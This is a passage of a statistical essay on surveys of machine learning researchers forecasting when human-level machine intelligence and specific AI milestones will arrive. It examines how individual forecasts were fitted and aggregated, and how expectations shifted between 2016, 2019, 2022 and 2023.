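Taken together, the newly contacted researchers gave human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of existing by 2034, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2107. These figures use the 2019 definition, under which machines must beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of tasks, and they combine 289 people's forecasts from both question framings. Zhang and colleagues published the years for every step in between:

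| Chance that HLMI exists | By |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 |
| 20% | 2041 |
| 30% | 2047 |
| 40% | 2054 |
| 50% | 2060 |
| 60% | 2068 |
| 70% | 2076 |
| 80% | 2088 |
| 90% | 2107 |

The curve gives HLMI about a 5% chance of existing by 2030, 18% by 2040, 34% by 2050 and 73% by 2080. So the group thought HLMI was unlikely in the 2020s, but gave a more than one in four chance that it would still not exist in 2080.

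### One curve, 289 opinions

The group's curve doesn't show how much the 289 respondents disagreed. Its 50% for 2060 could mean that they all think the odds are even, or that half are sure HLMI will exist by then and half are sure it won't. To give readers some idea of the differences, Zhang and colleagues plotted 50 randomly chosen individual forecasts behind the curve.

The answers about narrower achievements, which the team published in more detail, varied widely. Seventeen people estimated how many years it would take for an AI-written bestseller to become 50% likely, and their answers ranged from 3 to 1,000 years. For an AI that routinely proves publishable mathematical theorems, twenty people gave estimates ranging from 8 to 200 years, and one of them estimated that it would take 60,000 years to become 90% likely.

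*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) measures the spread of experts' forecasts in a later AI Impacts survey, which asked about automating all tasks or all occupations. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Some of this spread comes from the framing effect.

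The 95% confidence interval around the 2019 curve shows how precisely the survey measured the group's combined forecast, not the spread of individual forecasts. Adamczewski thought casual readers of the AI Impacts charts might miss the difference, and replaced the interval in those charts with a shaded area showing the middle half of individual forecasts.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three points, either probabilities for set dates or dates for set probabilities, depending on the framing. Probabilities and dates can't be averaged together, so the team first turned each person's points into a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives the probability that HLMI exists by each date.

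Full curves also make forecasts fairer to score. If someone thinks an event will probably happen by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, the forecast looks bad when judged on that one date, though it was only a week off. A curve gives a probability for every date, so a scorer can take the near miss into account.

The team used the gamma distribution, whose CDF is

*F*(*t*) = 1 / (Γ(*k*) *θ*<sup>*k*</sup>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> *x*<sup>*k*−1</sup> *e*<sup>−*x*/*θ*</sup> d*x*

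where *t* is the number of years since the survey, *k* is the shape and *θ* is the scale. The fraction at the front, which contains the gamma function Γ, just makes the total probability come to 100%.

The scale stretches the curve, so doubling it doubles the time needed to reach any given probability. The shape controls how the curve starts. With a shape of 1, an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each year. With a larger shape, the yearly chance starts near zero and grows, which suits a technology that hardly anyone expects next year.

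A computer fitted the curve to each respondent's three points by least squares. It found the shape and scale that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's at those points.

The team then took the median of the 289 shapes and the median of the 289 scales. The group's forecast is the gamma curve with those two values, an approach called the *median parameters method*. For the confidence interval, the team bootstrapped the forecast, recomputing both medians for each of 10,000 resamples of the respondents.

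The paper doesn't give the two medians, but they can be estimated closely from its results. A gamma curve with a shape of about 2.4 and a scale of about 19.7 years, counted from 2019, comes within one year of every date in the table above and within one percentage point of every probability the team published. Because these values are estimated from rounded results, the true medians may differ slightly.

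### Why another method gives the same 2060 but a different 2107

Grace and colleagues had also fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers for the 2016 forecasts, but they then combined them by averaging everyone's probability for each year. The GovAI team called this the *mean probabilities method*.

A made-up group of three shows how the methods differ. Ana, Ben and Carl have curves with a shape of 1 and scales of 10, 40 and 400 years, respectively. Ana expects HLMI soon, and Carl thinks it is probably centuries away.

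The median shape is 1 and the median scale is 40, so the median parameters method simply returns Ben's curve, 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/40</sup>. The mean probabilities method averages all three:

1 − (*e*<sup>−*t*/10</sup> + *e*<sup>−*t*/40</sup> + *e*<sup>−*t*/400</sup>) / 3

Setting each expression equal to 10%, 50% and 90% and solving for *t* gives the waiting times:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
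| Median parameters | 4.2 years | 27.7 years | 92 years |
| Mean probabilities | 2.6 years | 27.5 years | about 480 years |

The methods give nearly the same date for a 50% probability, because Ana raises the average about as much as Carl lowers it. For a 90% probability, their dates are centuries apart, because Ana and Ben are already practically certain and can't raise the average any further. It reaches 90% only when Carl's probability reaches 70%.

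The agreement at 50% depends on that balance. If Ana's scale were 30 years instead of 10, Ben would still be in the middle, so the median parameters method would still give 27.7 years, but the mean probabilities method would give about 42 years.

In the 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found that the two methods gave "remarkably close" 50% years for HLMI, but that the median parameters method produced a steeper curve. A steeper curve that crosses 50% at about the same date has a later 10% year and an earlier 90% year, so the 2016 method would have kept the 50% year near 2060 but put the 10% year before 2034 and the 90% year after 2107.

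The team published HLMI dates from the median parameters method only, but it published milestone dates from both median parameters and mean probabilities. For an AI-written bestseller, the two methods gave 50% years of 2034.1 and 2034.8, but the 75% year was 2041.6 by median parameters and 2067.3 by mean probabilities. For theorem proving, the 50% years were about two years apart and the 75% years about 40 years apart.

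The 2016 results depended more on the calculation method than the 2019 results did. For a robot that can assemble any Lego set, the 50% year in the 2016 data is 2035 by median parameters and 2025 by mean probabilities, while the 2019 data give 2028 and 2027. Between the surveys, the date therefore moved seven years earlier by the first method and two years later by the second. The choice of method mattered less for HLMI, moving the 2016 survey's 50% year only from 2061 to 2058.

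The team also tried LOESS (locally estimated scatterplot smoothing), which doesn't assume a gamma curve or any other formula. LOESS estimates the probability for each year by fitting a small regression to the answers near that year, and the estimates together form a smooth line. This line also rose less steeply than the median parameters curve. All three methods gave a 50% year of about 2060.

### Should the team have changed the method?

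The team's pre-analysis plan specified the mean probabilities method. That method gave almost the same headline date, so the team is unlikely to have changed methods to get a more striking result.

Zhang and colleagues justified the switch by citing evidence that taking the median of the parameters makes forecasts more accurate. They also said that the method is simpler to compute, less sensitive to outliers, and less likely to squeeze the group's probabilities towards the middle.

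The evidence on accuracy comes from *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief* (2017), led by Joe Tidwell, which compared ways of turning a few answers into a full curve and of combining many people's curves. Least squares gave the most accurate individual forecasts, which supports part of what the GovAI team did. But exponential curves, which are gamma curves with a shape of 1, predicted better than general gamma curves, even though the latter matched people's answers more closely. Tidwell suspected that the more flexible gamma curves were fitting noise. For groups, a Bayesian mixture of the individual forecasts performed best, rather than a curve built from median parameters.

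Such studies also cannot score long-range HLMI forecasts, such as those for 2060, because the outcomes are not yet known. Tidwell found that the choice of model mattered most when events happened long after the last date people had been asked about, and advised caution in treating such forecasts as what the crowd believed.

The outlier argument is stronger for the late dates than for the 50% year. If Carl's scale were 4,000 years instead of 400, the 50% point under the mean probabilities method would move only from 27.5 years to about 31, because one person's probability can't fall below zero. The 90% point would move from about 480 years to about 4,800. Outliers are a fair worry in this survey because a respondent answered 60,000 years.

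But researchers who expect a very long wait are not always outliers. If a fifth of researchers gave HLMI almost no chance this century, the average probability for 2100 could not be much above 80%, which would accurately reflect the group's views. The median parameters method would largely exclude that fifth's doubts.

The argument about squeezing is strongest when people know different things. Suppose three forecasters each have a separate piece of evidence and each put an event at 80%. Their combined evidence might justify 95%, but the average is still 80%. Machine learning researchers, though, mostly read the same papers and see the same results. Their disagreement about HLMI probably comes more from how they interpret that evidence. If so, there is less reason to make the group's forecast more confident than its average member's.

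Instead of averaging the probabilities for each year, a forecaster can average the years for each probability, which statisticians call averaging quantiles. When everyone's curve has the same shape, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Carl, the median parameters method is similar, but it takes the median year for each probability instead of the mean. The evidence on whether averaging quantiles improves forecasts is mixed. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) proved that it always gives a narrower forecast than averaging probabilities, with the same mean, and argued that this could make the forecast better. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested it on data from 49 studies of expert judgment and found that the narrower forecasts were often too narrow. In 28 of the 49 studies, Cooke could reject the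 hypothesis that the averaged forecast was statistically accurate.

The choice also depends on what the curve is for. The median parameters curve describes a typical respondent's uncertainty and mostly leaves out disagreement between respondents. The wider mean probabilities curve includes both. Someone who considers all 289 respondents equally likely to be right should adopt it as their own forecast. A government planning for HLMI is in roughly that position, so the mean probabilities curve seems better for this purpose.

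### Two people who became the year 2404

The median parameters method has another weakness, which the paper doesn't discuss. It takes the median of the shape and the median of the scale separately, so it can combine one person's shape with another person's scale, even though the two are only meaningful together.

The clearest case comes from the team's own results, where two members of the panel sample forecast when AI would be able to sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into the right groups. One gave it a 50% chance within 10 years. The other gave it 25%, and a gamma curve through that person's answers reaches 50% after about 60 years. The team's table gives 2404 as the year when the combined forecast reaches 50%, while the mean probabilities method gives 2033.

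In a reconstruction of the error, the first person's curve has a shape of about 3.8 and a scale of about 3 years, so it rises late but fast. The second person's has a shape of about 0.4 and a scale of about 430 years, so it rises early and then very slowly. The median of two numbers is their average, so the combined curve has a shape of about 2.1 and a scale of about 217 years. It rises late and slowly, reaching 50% after nearly 390 years, far later than either person's curve does.

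With 289 people, the medians are much more stable, and the agreement between methods at 2060 suggests that the HLMI forecast was not affected so dramatically. The possibility of such an effect is still a good reason to prefer a method that keeps each person's curve intact. Adamczewski took the median of everyone's probability for each year, which keeps the curves intact and resists outliers, but had very low confidence that this was better than taking the mean.

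### What the gamma curve adds to the answers

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and each respondent gave three answers, so the curve usually can't match all of them. For example, if a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40, the only gamma curve through both points reaches 90% after about 105 years. If the respondent instead put the 90% chance at 200 years, no gamma curve fits all three answers.

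Adamczewski found that when this happened in the AI Impacts data, least squares tended to match two of the answers well and fit the third poorly, and the third was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent had given an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. That difference of ten percentage points changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. When Adamczewski refitted the data with curves that passed through all three points, however, the group's forecast barely changed. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, so bad fits are probably not a serious problem for the 2060 figure either.

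The other problem is that every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the method assumes that HLMI will arrive some day. A respondent might give it a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 50, and suspect that it may never happen. The fitted curve would still reach 50%, more than 150 years from now, and keep rising towards 100%, although the respondent made no such forecast.

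Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this and thought it partly explained why the median parameters curve was so steep. It could explain the difference from LOESS, which doesn't have to reach 100%, but not the difference from the mean probabilities method, which starts from the same gamma curves. That second difference comes from how the team combined people's forecasts. The later dates in the table are less reliable than the earlier ones, and 2107 is the least reliable.

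### What does 2060 mean?

As a group, the researchers gave human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of existing by 2060, about 40 years after the survey, and an even chance of coming later or never. People often shorten results like this to "experts expect human-level AI in 2060", which the group did not predict.

On the published curve, HLMI is more likely to arrive between 2045 and 2050 (8.1%) than in the five years after 2060 (6.9%), although 2060 is the year by which its chance of having arrived reaches 50%. The 50% year falls later than the peak because the curve has a long tail of late dates. No five-year period is so much more likely than the others that it could be called the expected date.

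The 50% probability of HLMI by 2060 comes from combining the researchers' curves, so it doesn't mean that half of them think HLMI will exist by then.

Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of only the 50% year. For the 2019 survey, a fair summary is that researchers thought HLMI was unlikely by 2041 (20%) but likely by 2088 (80%). This is barely longer than giving one year, and it shows the uncertainty clearly.

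For many decisions, the early part of the curve matters more than the middle. Someone choosing a career or writing a law in 2019 had good reason to care about a 10% chance of HLMI by 2034, particularly if it would change most of what they were planning for. The date for a 10% chance would have been even earlier under the mean probabilities method.

The early part of the forecast is also the first that can be checked. The group gave HLMI, as defined in 2019, only a 5% chance of existing by 2030. If it exists by then, that will be fairly strong evidence that the group underestimated the pace of progress. If it doesn't, that will be only weak evidence in favour of the group's forecast, since a forecast of 1% or 20% would have fit the outcome almost as well.

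## Did researchers' expectations change after 2016?

Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of researchers newly contacted in 2019 with those of everyone who had answered in 2016, and compared 49 panel members' answers with their own earlier ones. The newly contacted researchers gave almost the same dates as the 2016 respondents, while the panel members gave much later dates than they had before.

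| Chance that HLMI exists | All respondents, 2016 | New respondents, 2019 | Panel, 2016 | Panel, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 30% | 2045 | 2047 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 50% | 2058 | 2060 | 2062 | 2076 |
| 70% | 2074 | 2076 | 2077 | 2097 |
| 90% | 2106 | 2107 | 2105 | 2134 |

All these dates come from the median parameters method, which is why the 50% year for 2016 is 2058 rather than 2061, as in the original paper. The column for new respondents uses the easier 2019 definition of HLMI, and the other three use the 2016 definition.

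Forecasts from the separate 2016 and 2019 samples differ by no more than three years at any probability. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that opinion was stable, but the surveys were too close together to show whether researchers had settled on a date around 2060 or would always answer "about 40 years". Respondents gave their forecasts as a number of years from the day they answered, and the 50% forecast was 42 years in 2016 and 41 years in 2019.

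### Is a two-year difference more than chance?

The team used a randomisation test, which starts by assuming that nothing changed between the surveys. If so, it shouldn't matter which survey a forecast came from. A computer pools all the forecasts, splits them at random into a fake "2016" group and a fake "2019" group, works out the combined curve for each, and measures the gap between the two curves. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

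The team measured the gap between the curves in two ways, over the years 2019 to 2080. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical distance between them, was 4.3 percentage points. The Wasserstein metric, the area between them, was equivalent to an average distance of about 3 points. Random deals produced a gap at least as large as the real one 65% of the time on the first measure and 60% on the second, so chance alone could easily produce a difference this small. When the team added the panel's 2019 answers to those of the new respondents, the gap widened, but random deals still produced at least as large an area 29% of the time.

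The test can miss a real change, so a high p-value doesn't show that researchers' expectations stayed the same. If the gaps from random reshuffling roughly follow a bell curve, the published figures imply that the 50% year would have had to move by about six or seven years for the change to be statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a shift of four years in either direction.

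### What the easier definition could hide

The two samples also forecast different things, which is a bigger problem. The 2019 definition was easier to meet, so the forecast date should have been earlier if researchers' views had not changed. It was two years later, so researchers may have become more pessimistic about the pace of progress without the comparison showing it.

How much pessimism the difference in definitions could mask depends on how many years it shifts forecasts, and the evidence on this is poor. Grace noted in 2017 that earlier surveys, several of which used looser definitions, had median 50% dates between 2035 and 2050. The closest equivalent from the 2016 survey was 2057, and Grace thought the stricter wording was part of the reason it was later. The effect could be anywhere up to about 20 years, but the earlier surveys also asked different people at different times.

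The panel provides another estimate. In the autumn of 2019, panel members answering under the old definition gave a 50% year of 2076, 16 years later than new respondents gave under the easier one. In 2016, the panel members' 50% year was already four years later than the full sample's, so the definition might account for the other 12 years. If that were right, the field's expectations would have moved about 14 years later since 2016, with the new definition offsetting most of the change. But this calculation rests on 49 people, and their own shift could be due to chance.

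The other differences in wording, such as the 2016 instructions about feasibility and undisturbed science, probably have the opposite effect, but nobody knows whether they outweigh the lower bar. GovAI could have found out by giving each definition to a random half of the new respondents.

Better evidence came in 2022, when AI Impacts asked a new sample of NeurIPS and ICML authors the 2016 question in its original wording and combined the answers with the original method. The 50% year was 2060, compared with 2061 in 2016. It is simpler to suppose that the field's expectations never moved very far, though researchers could have become much more pessimistic by 2019 and changed their minds back by the summer of 2022, since GPT-3 came out in between. The longer gap also shows that researchers were not just repeating a fixed number of years, because HLMI went from 45 years away in 2016 to about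 37 years away in 2022.

The HLMI forecasts were stable until 2022, but some other forecasts about automation changed. The year by which respondents expected a 50% chance of full automation of labour moved from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, though only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Respondents in 2022 also gave later dates than those in 2016 for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and an earlier date only for AI researchers.

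### Forty-nine people, asked twice

The 49 people in the panel answered in both 2016 and 2019, so their responses can show individual changes of mind that would cancel out in a comparison of two separate samples. Each person saw the same definition and framing both times. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, no one had previously asked the same people to forecast AI progress twice.

In the researchers' combined forecast, the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing moved from 2062 to 2076, and its chance of existing by 2060 fell from 47% to just over 30%. Randomisation tests gave p-values of 0.10 for the area between the two forecast curves and 0.11 for the largest distance between them, so a gap this large would turn up about one time in ten even if expectations had not changed.

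The combined curve mixes people who answered in two different forms, and their raw answers tell different stories. These are the medians:

| What panel members gave | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities (27 people)** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| **Fixed years (22 people)** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
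| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The surveys were three years apart, so a fair comparison uses calendar dates rather than the number of years until each date. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moved the date four years earlier, from 2063 to 2059. The 10% and 90% dates each moved about six years later, so there is no clear direction. The average answers fell sharply (the mean wait for a 50% chance went from 453 years to 125), but a few extreme answers can cause that in a group of 27.

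In the fixed-years group, median probabilities fell by half or more at every time horizon between the 2016 and 2019 surveys. The means fell too, from 42% to 25% for the 40-year question. The drop is more striking because the 40-year period ended in 2059 rather than 2056, so a person whose views hadn't changed should have given a slightly higher probability in 2019.

For each group, the team ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks people's changes by size to check whether the increases outweigh the decreases. They used a version that allows for each person having given three answers. The p-value was 0.86 for the fixed-probabilities group and 0.026 for the fixed-years group.

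The p-value of 0.026 is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but it would narrowly miss significance under Holm's correction for two tests, which requires the smaller p-value to be no higher than 0.025. The result also comes from 22 people, so a few different answers could have changed whether it was significant.

The p-value of 0.86 is also poor evidence that expectations were stable, because with 27 people whose answers range over centuries, the test could detect only a large and consistent change. The p-value of 0.10 from the combined curves is weak evidence that the panel's expectations changed, and it doesn't support stability either.

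Zhang and colleagues interpreted the panel result in two ways. In the abstract, they wrote that the change was not significant "likely due to the small size of our panel sample", which suggests that a larger panel would have confirmed the change. In the conclusion, they listed the absence of a significant change with their other evidence for stability. The data don't strongly support either interpretation. They suggested that future work follow a larger group for longer than three years, which seems right.

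The 14-year figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the fixed-years group's 50% dates come mostly from extending the fitted curves, and small changes in low probabilities can move those dates a lot. If HLMI had the same chance of arriving every year, a 22% chance within 40 years would imply a 50% chance within about 112 years, and a 10% chance within 40 years would imply a 50% chance within about 263. The team's gamma curves are more flexible than this, and taking medians across 49 people reduces the effect, but the combined date of 2076 still depends partly on dates that nobody was asked about.

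### Why would the panel expect HLMI later?

Panel members saw the stricter definition both times, so it can't explain the shift in their forecasts. At most, it helps explain why their 2019 forecast was so much later than the new respondents'.

The shift also can't be explained by early forecasters dropping out alone, since the comparison is between the same 49 people in both years. But their 2016 medians were already different, at 47 years and 22%, compared with the 40 years and 30% that AI Impacts reported for everyone who took that survey. This fits with the low share of Asian-educated researchers among the 49, and it means that the views of the other 300 or so may not have changed in the same way.

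Selection could also skew the result if researchers who had become more sceptical since 2016 were keener to answer again, perhaps because they wanted to correct their earlier forecast. The panel would then show a real change among its members that wasn't representative of the original group. The team's background data can't rule this out, since nobody knows how the views of those who didn't reply had changed.

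Chance could account for the whole shift. If many respondents had no settled date in mind, the same person might give quite different answers a week apart, let alone three years. However, when a group's first answers are unusually late partly by chance, its second answers tend to move back towards the average. The panel's forecasts instead started out later than the full sample's and then moved further away.

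Panel members might also really have become more doubtful, but their answers about narrower milestones are weak evidence of this. Some of them did give later dates for those milestones as well (p = 0.04 in the fixed-probabilities framing). However, the 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public, which should come later even if nobody's views have changed.

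The 14-year difference seems at least as likely to reflect a small real shift and a lot of noise as a real change of that size. The 2022 survey is evidence against a large, lasting shift across the field, but it can't show what these 49 people later expected, because AI Impacts drew a new sample.

### From 2060 to 2047

AI Impacts ran its next survey in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues released the results in a preprint (2024), and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported them together with the 2022 results in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. The 2023 survey had 2,778, or 15% of the people it reached. Not all of them forecast HLMI, because each respondent saw only some of the questions.

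| Survey | HLMI forecasts | Definition | Method | 10% year | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2016 | Mean probabilities | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2016, recomputed | Same survey | 2016 | Median parameters | 2032 | 2058 |
| 2019, new respondents | 289 | 2019 | Median parameters | 2034 | 2060 |
| 2019, panel | 49 | 2016 | Median parameters | 2042 | 2076 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2016 | Mean probabilities | 2029 | 2060 |
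| 2023 | 1,714 | 2016 | Mean probabilities | 2027 | 2047 |

The 259 for 2016 counts responses before the team removed unusable ones. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. Some later works give other figures. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on when computers might host minds with welfare, puts the 2022 date at 2050, ten years too early.

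Rows are safe to compare only if they share a method, and this matters most for the 10% year. The 2016 answers give a 10% year of 2025 by one method and 2032 by the other. The difference in method could therefore account for all of the apparent shift in the 10% year from 2034 in the 2019 survey to 2029 in the 2022 survey.

The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 share a definition and a method, so they are the easiest to compare. The 50% year moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in about 14 months. The second change was statistically significant (p = 0.0001) when the team tested the fixed-probabilities answers with Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers.

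The year by which researchers forecast a 10% chance of HLMI moved slightly later, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. The bigger change was in the middle of the curve, where many more researchers came to think that HLMI was likely in the 2030s and 2040s.

A change in who took part probably doesn't explain the drop. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 survey added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal. But the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else. A different mix of nationalities is also unlikely to be the explanation. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so even going from a sample with no Asian-educated researchers to one made up entirely of them would not move the date by 13 years.

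The framing of the question can't explain the shorter 2023 forecast either. In 2023, the 50% year was, as usual, sooner for people asked to give dates (17 years away) than for people asked to give probabilities (34 years away). Even 34 years is shorter than the 2022 figure of 37 years, which combined both framings.

It is harder to establish what changed researchers' minds. Grace and colleagues wrote that the 2023 survey followed an eventful year, which included the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters about AI safety and the first moves towards regulation in several countries. The preprint also listed GPT-4, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The team gave these events as background and did not test whether they explained the shift. The survey had no question about why people's forecasts had changed, and different people answered in 2022 and 2023.

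ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious possible causes of the change. Researchers had known about large language models for years, and GPT-3 had not moved the forecast date in the 2022 survey, so either the newer systems were better than they had expected or using them made the progress harder to dismiss. The letters and publicity could also have made it more acceptable to give early dates in a survey. The surveys can't separate these explanations because the releases, letters and publicity all came within the same few months.

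A general belief in faster progress seems to be an incomplete explanation. The forecast date for HLMI moved earlier by about a third of the time that had separated it from 2022. A proportional change would have brought a task that was ten years away forward by three or four years, but the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers may have come to see fewer obstacles between those tasks and HLMI. The HLMI question is also vaguer, so answers to it may be more sensitive to the mood of the moment.

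The forecast date for full automation of labour moved earlier too, from 2164 to 2116, and that change was also significant. But it was still almost 70 years later than the date for HLMI, so the old contradiction between the answers to the two questions persisted after the events of 2023.

In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods, still gave 2047, the date from the 2023 survey, as AI researchers' forecast. The respondents had answered in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, and forecasts elsewhere have moved since. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the announcement of the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds*. Metaculus users are not a sample of machine learning researchers and were answering a different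 question, but a shift of 22 years makes it doubtful that researchers would still answer 2047.

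## Which milestones did they expect, and what happened?

Respondents estimated when AI would reach particular milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant or writing a novel that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list. Some of the forecast dates have passed, so those forecasts can now be checked, unlike the forecast of an even chance of HLMI by 2060. Each respondent forecast only three milestones, so each date is based on a few dozen answers.

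Eighteen of the milestones came from the 32 in the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues consulted AI researchers about what to add. They wanted events that were easy to understand, clear enough to judge whether they had happened, and important if they did. The paper's text mentions four additions, but its results list five: finding a serious software vulnerability, winning the final of the DEF CON hacking contest, driving better than the median human, assembling an IKEA chair, and completing open-world video games faster than people can. The tables of raw answers omit the video game milestone, which may be why the counts differ.

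### Why an earlier date means more than a later one

In the 2016 survey, a milestone counted as *feasible* if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. The GovAI team instead asked when someone would publicly achieve each milestone, because that is easier to check.

Because of this change, a later date in 2019 is little evidence that researchers changed their minds, but an earlier date is stronger evidence. For example, a researcher might think that AI could write a bestseller from 2040, but that nobody will publish one before 2045. They would answer 2040 in the first survey and 2045 in the second without having changed their mind. If they instead answered 2034 in the second survey, they must now expect feasibility by 2034 at the latest, because AI can't achieve something before it is feasible.

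This argument works only if the task stayed the same, and some tasks changed. The 2016 wording in Grace and colleagues required a robot to assemble any LEGO set with non-specialised hardware. The 2019 version allowed specialised hardware, which is easier, so an earlier LEGO date doesn't necessarily mean more optimism. Several other tasks became harder. The history essay changed from a high school essay to a ten-page college paper. In 2016 a song only had to be "good enough" for the US Top 40, and a novel or short story good enough for the bestseller list, but the 2019 version required the song and the novel to actually make those lists.

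The table gives the year by which each combined forecast reached a 50% probability. The decimals are fractions of a year, so 2034.1 is early in 2034, and a minus sign means the date moved earlier. The last column repeats the comparison using the mean probabilities method, which the team had originally planned to use.

| Milestone | Feasible (2016 survey) | Achieved (2019 survey) | Change in years | Change by mean probabilities |
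|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2059.9 | 2030.6 | −29.3 | −18.5 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2058.8 | 2034.1 | −24.7 | −14.7 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2056.0 | 2044.1 | −11.9 | −18.0 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2033.7 | 2024.3 | −9.4 | −2.3 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2034.8 | 2025.4 | −9.4 | −0.8 |
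| Compose a Top 40 song | 2038.9 | 2031.2 | −7.7 | +0.1 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2035.3 | 2028.4 | −6.9 | +2.0 |
| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 2041.1 | 2034.6 | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| Explain its moves in computer games | 2033.1 | 2029.3 | −3.8 | +0.4 |
| Write simple Python code | 2031.4 | 2028.3 | −3.1 | +2.9 |
| Transcribe speech | 2026.6 | 2024.9 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2025.8 | 2024.8 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
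| Recognise an object after one picture | 2031.1 | 2030.5 | −0.6 | +2.1 |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 2024.4 | 2025.5 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Write a history essay | 2025.3 | 2026.9 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Fold laundry | 2024.1 | 2026.2 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020.6 | 2022.8 | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| Provide phone banking | 2022.4 | 2025.9 | +3.5 | +1.5 |

Among the new milestones, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of finding a software vulnerability by 2024.8, beating human speed records in open-world games by 2025.5, winning the hacking final by 2027.9, driving better than the median human by 2028.8, and assembling the IKEA chair by 2028.9.

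### How far did opinion move?

Thirteen of the 18 dates moved earlier. The largest shifts were for the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, and for the bestseller, whose forecast date moved from about 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues thought the bestseller forecast might have changed because of advances in language models, such as Google's BERT in 2018.

By the mean probabilities method, though, only seven of the 18 milestones moved earlier. The 11 later dates don't show that researchers had become more pessimistic, because achieving a feat takes longer than making it feasible. But the claim that researchers brought most milestones forward depends on the method. It is much safer for the Putnam, the bestseller and theorem proving, which moved at least 11 years earlier by both methods.

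A change in the question could also have produced earlier dates. In the fixed-years framing, respondents estimated how likely each milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years in the 2016 survey, but within 1, 5 and 10 years in the 2019 survey, and the shorter periods might have made events seem closer. Both surveys included the 10-year question, and the other framing used the same three probabilities each time, so the raw medians allow a fairer comparison.

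| Milestone | Chance within 10 years, 2016 | Chance within 10 years, 2019 | Years to an even chance, 2016 | Years to an even chance, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 5% | 50% | 35 | 12.5 |
| Bestseller | 1% | 20% | 30 | 15 |
| Theorems | 5% | 12% | 50 | 20 |

The people who gave dates saw no new time periods, but their median wait for these three milestones still fell by half or more. Opinion on the three therefore probably did change, although each median comes from only 12 to 27 people. The one panel member who forecast when AI would write a bestseller in both surveys raised the estimate from 50 years to 70.

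The team used randomisation tests like those for HLMI, with the same two measures of the gap between the 2016 and 2019 curves. The two measures gave different results. On the area between the curves, the shifts for the Putnam, Atari and grouping images were significant before any correction for multiple tests. On the largest vertical gap, the paper's text reports no significant shifts, although its table gives p = 0.01 for the Putnam. The shift for the bestseller narrowly missed significance on both measures (p = 0.055 and 0.07), and the shift for theorem proving wasn't close (p = 0.27 on both).

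The team also tested all 18 milestones together. For the area measure, the p-values were about 0.003 with two ways of combining the results and 0.07 with a third. For the vertical gap, all the p-values were 0.17 or higher.

The area between the curves seems a better measure here than the largest vertical gap. Many milestone curves climb from near zero to near 100% within a few years, so shifting one slightly in time creates a large vertical gap. The two Angry Birds curves are about two years apart, but the largest gap between them is 48 percentage points, and random reshuffling produces a gap at least that large 87% of the time. A measure that varies this much by chance will miss many real changes. Even so, the area test supports a shift for only a few milestones, not a general speeding-up.

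### No visible link with HLMI

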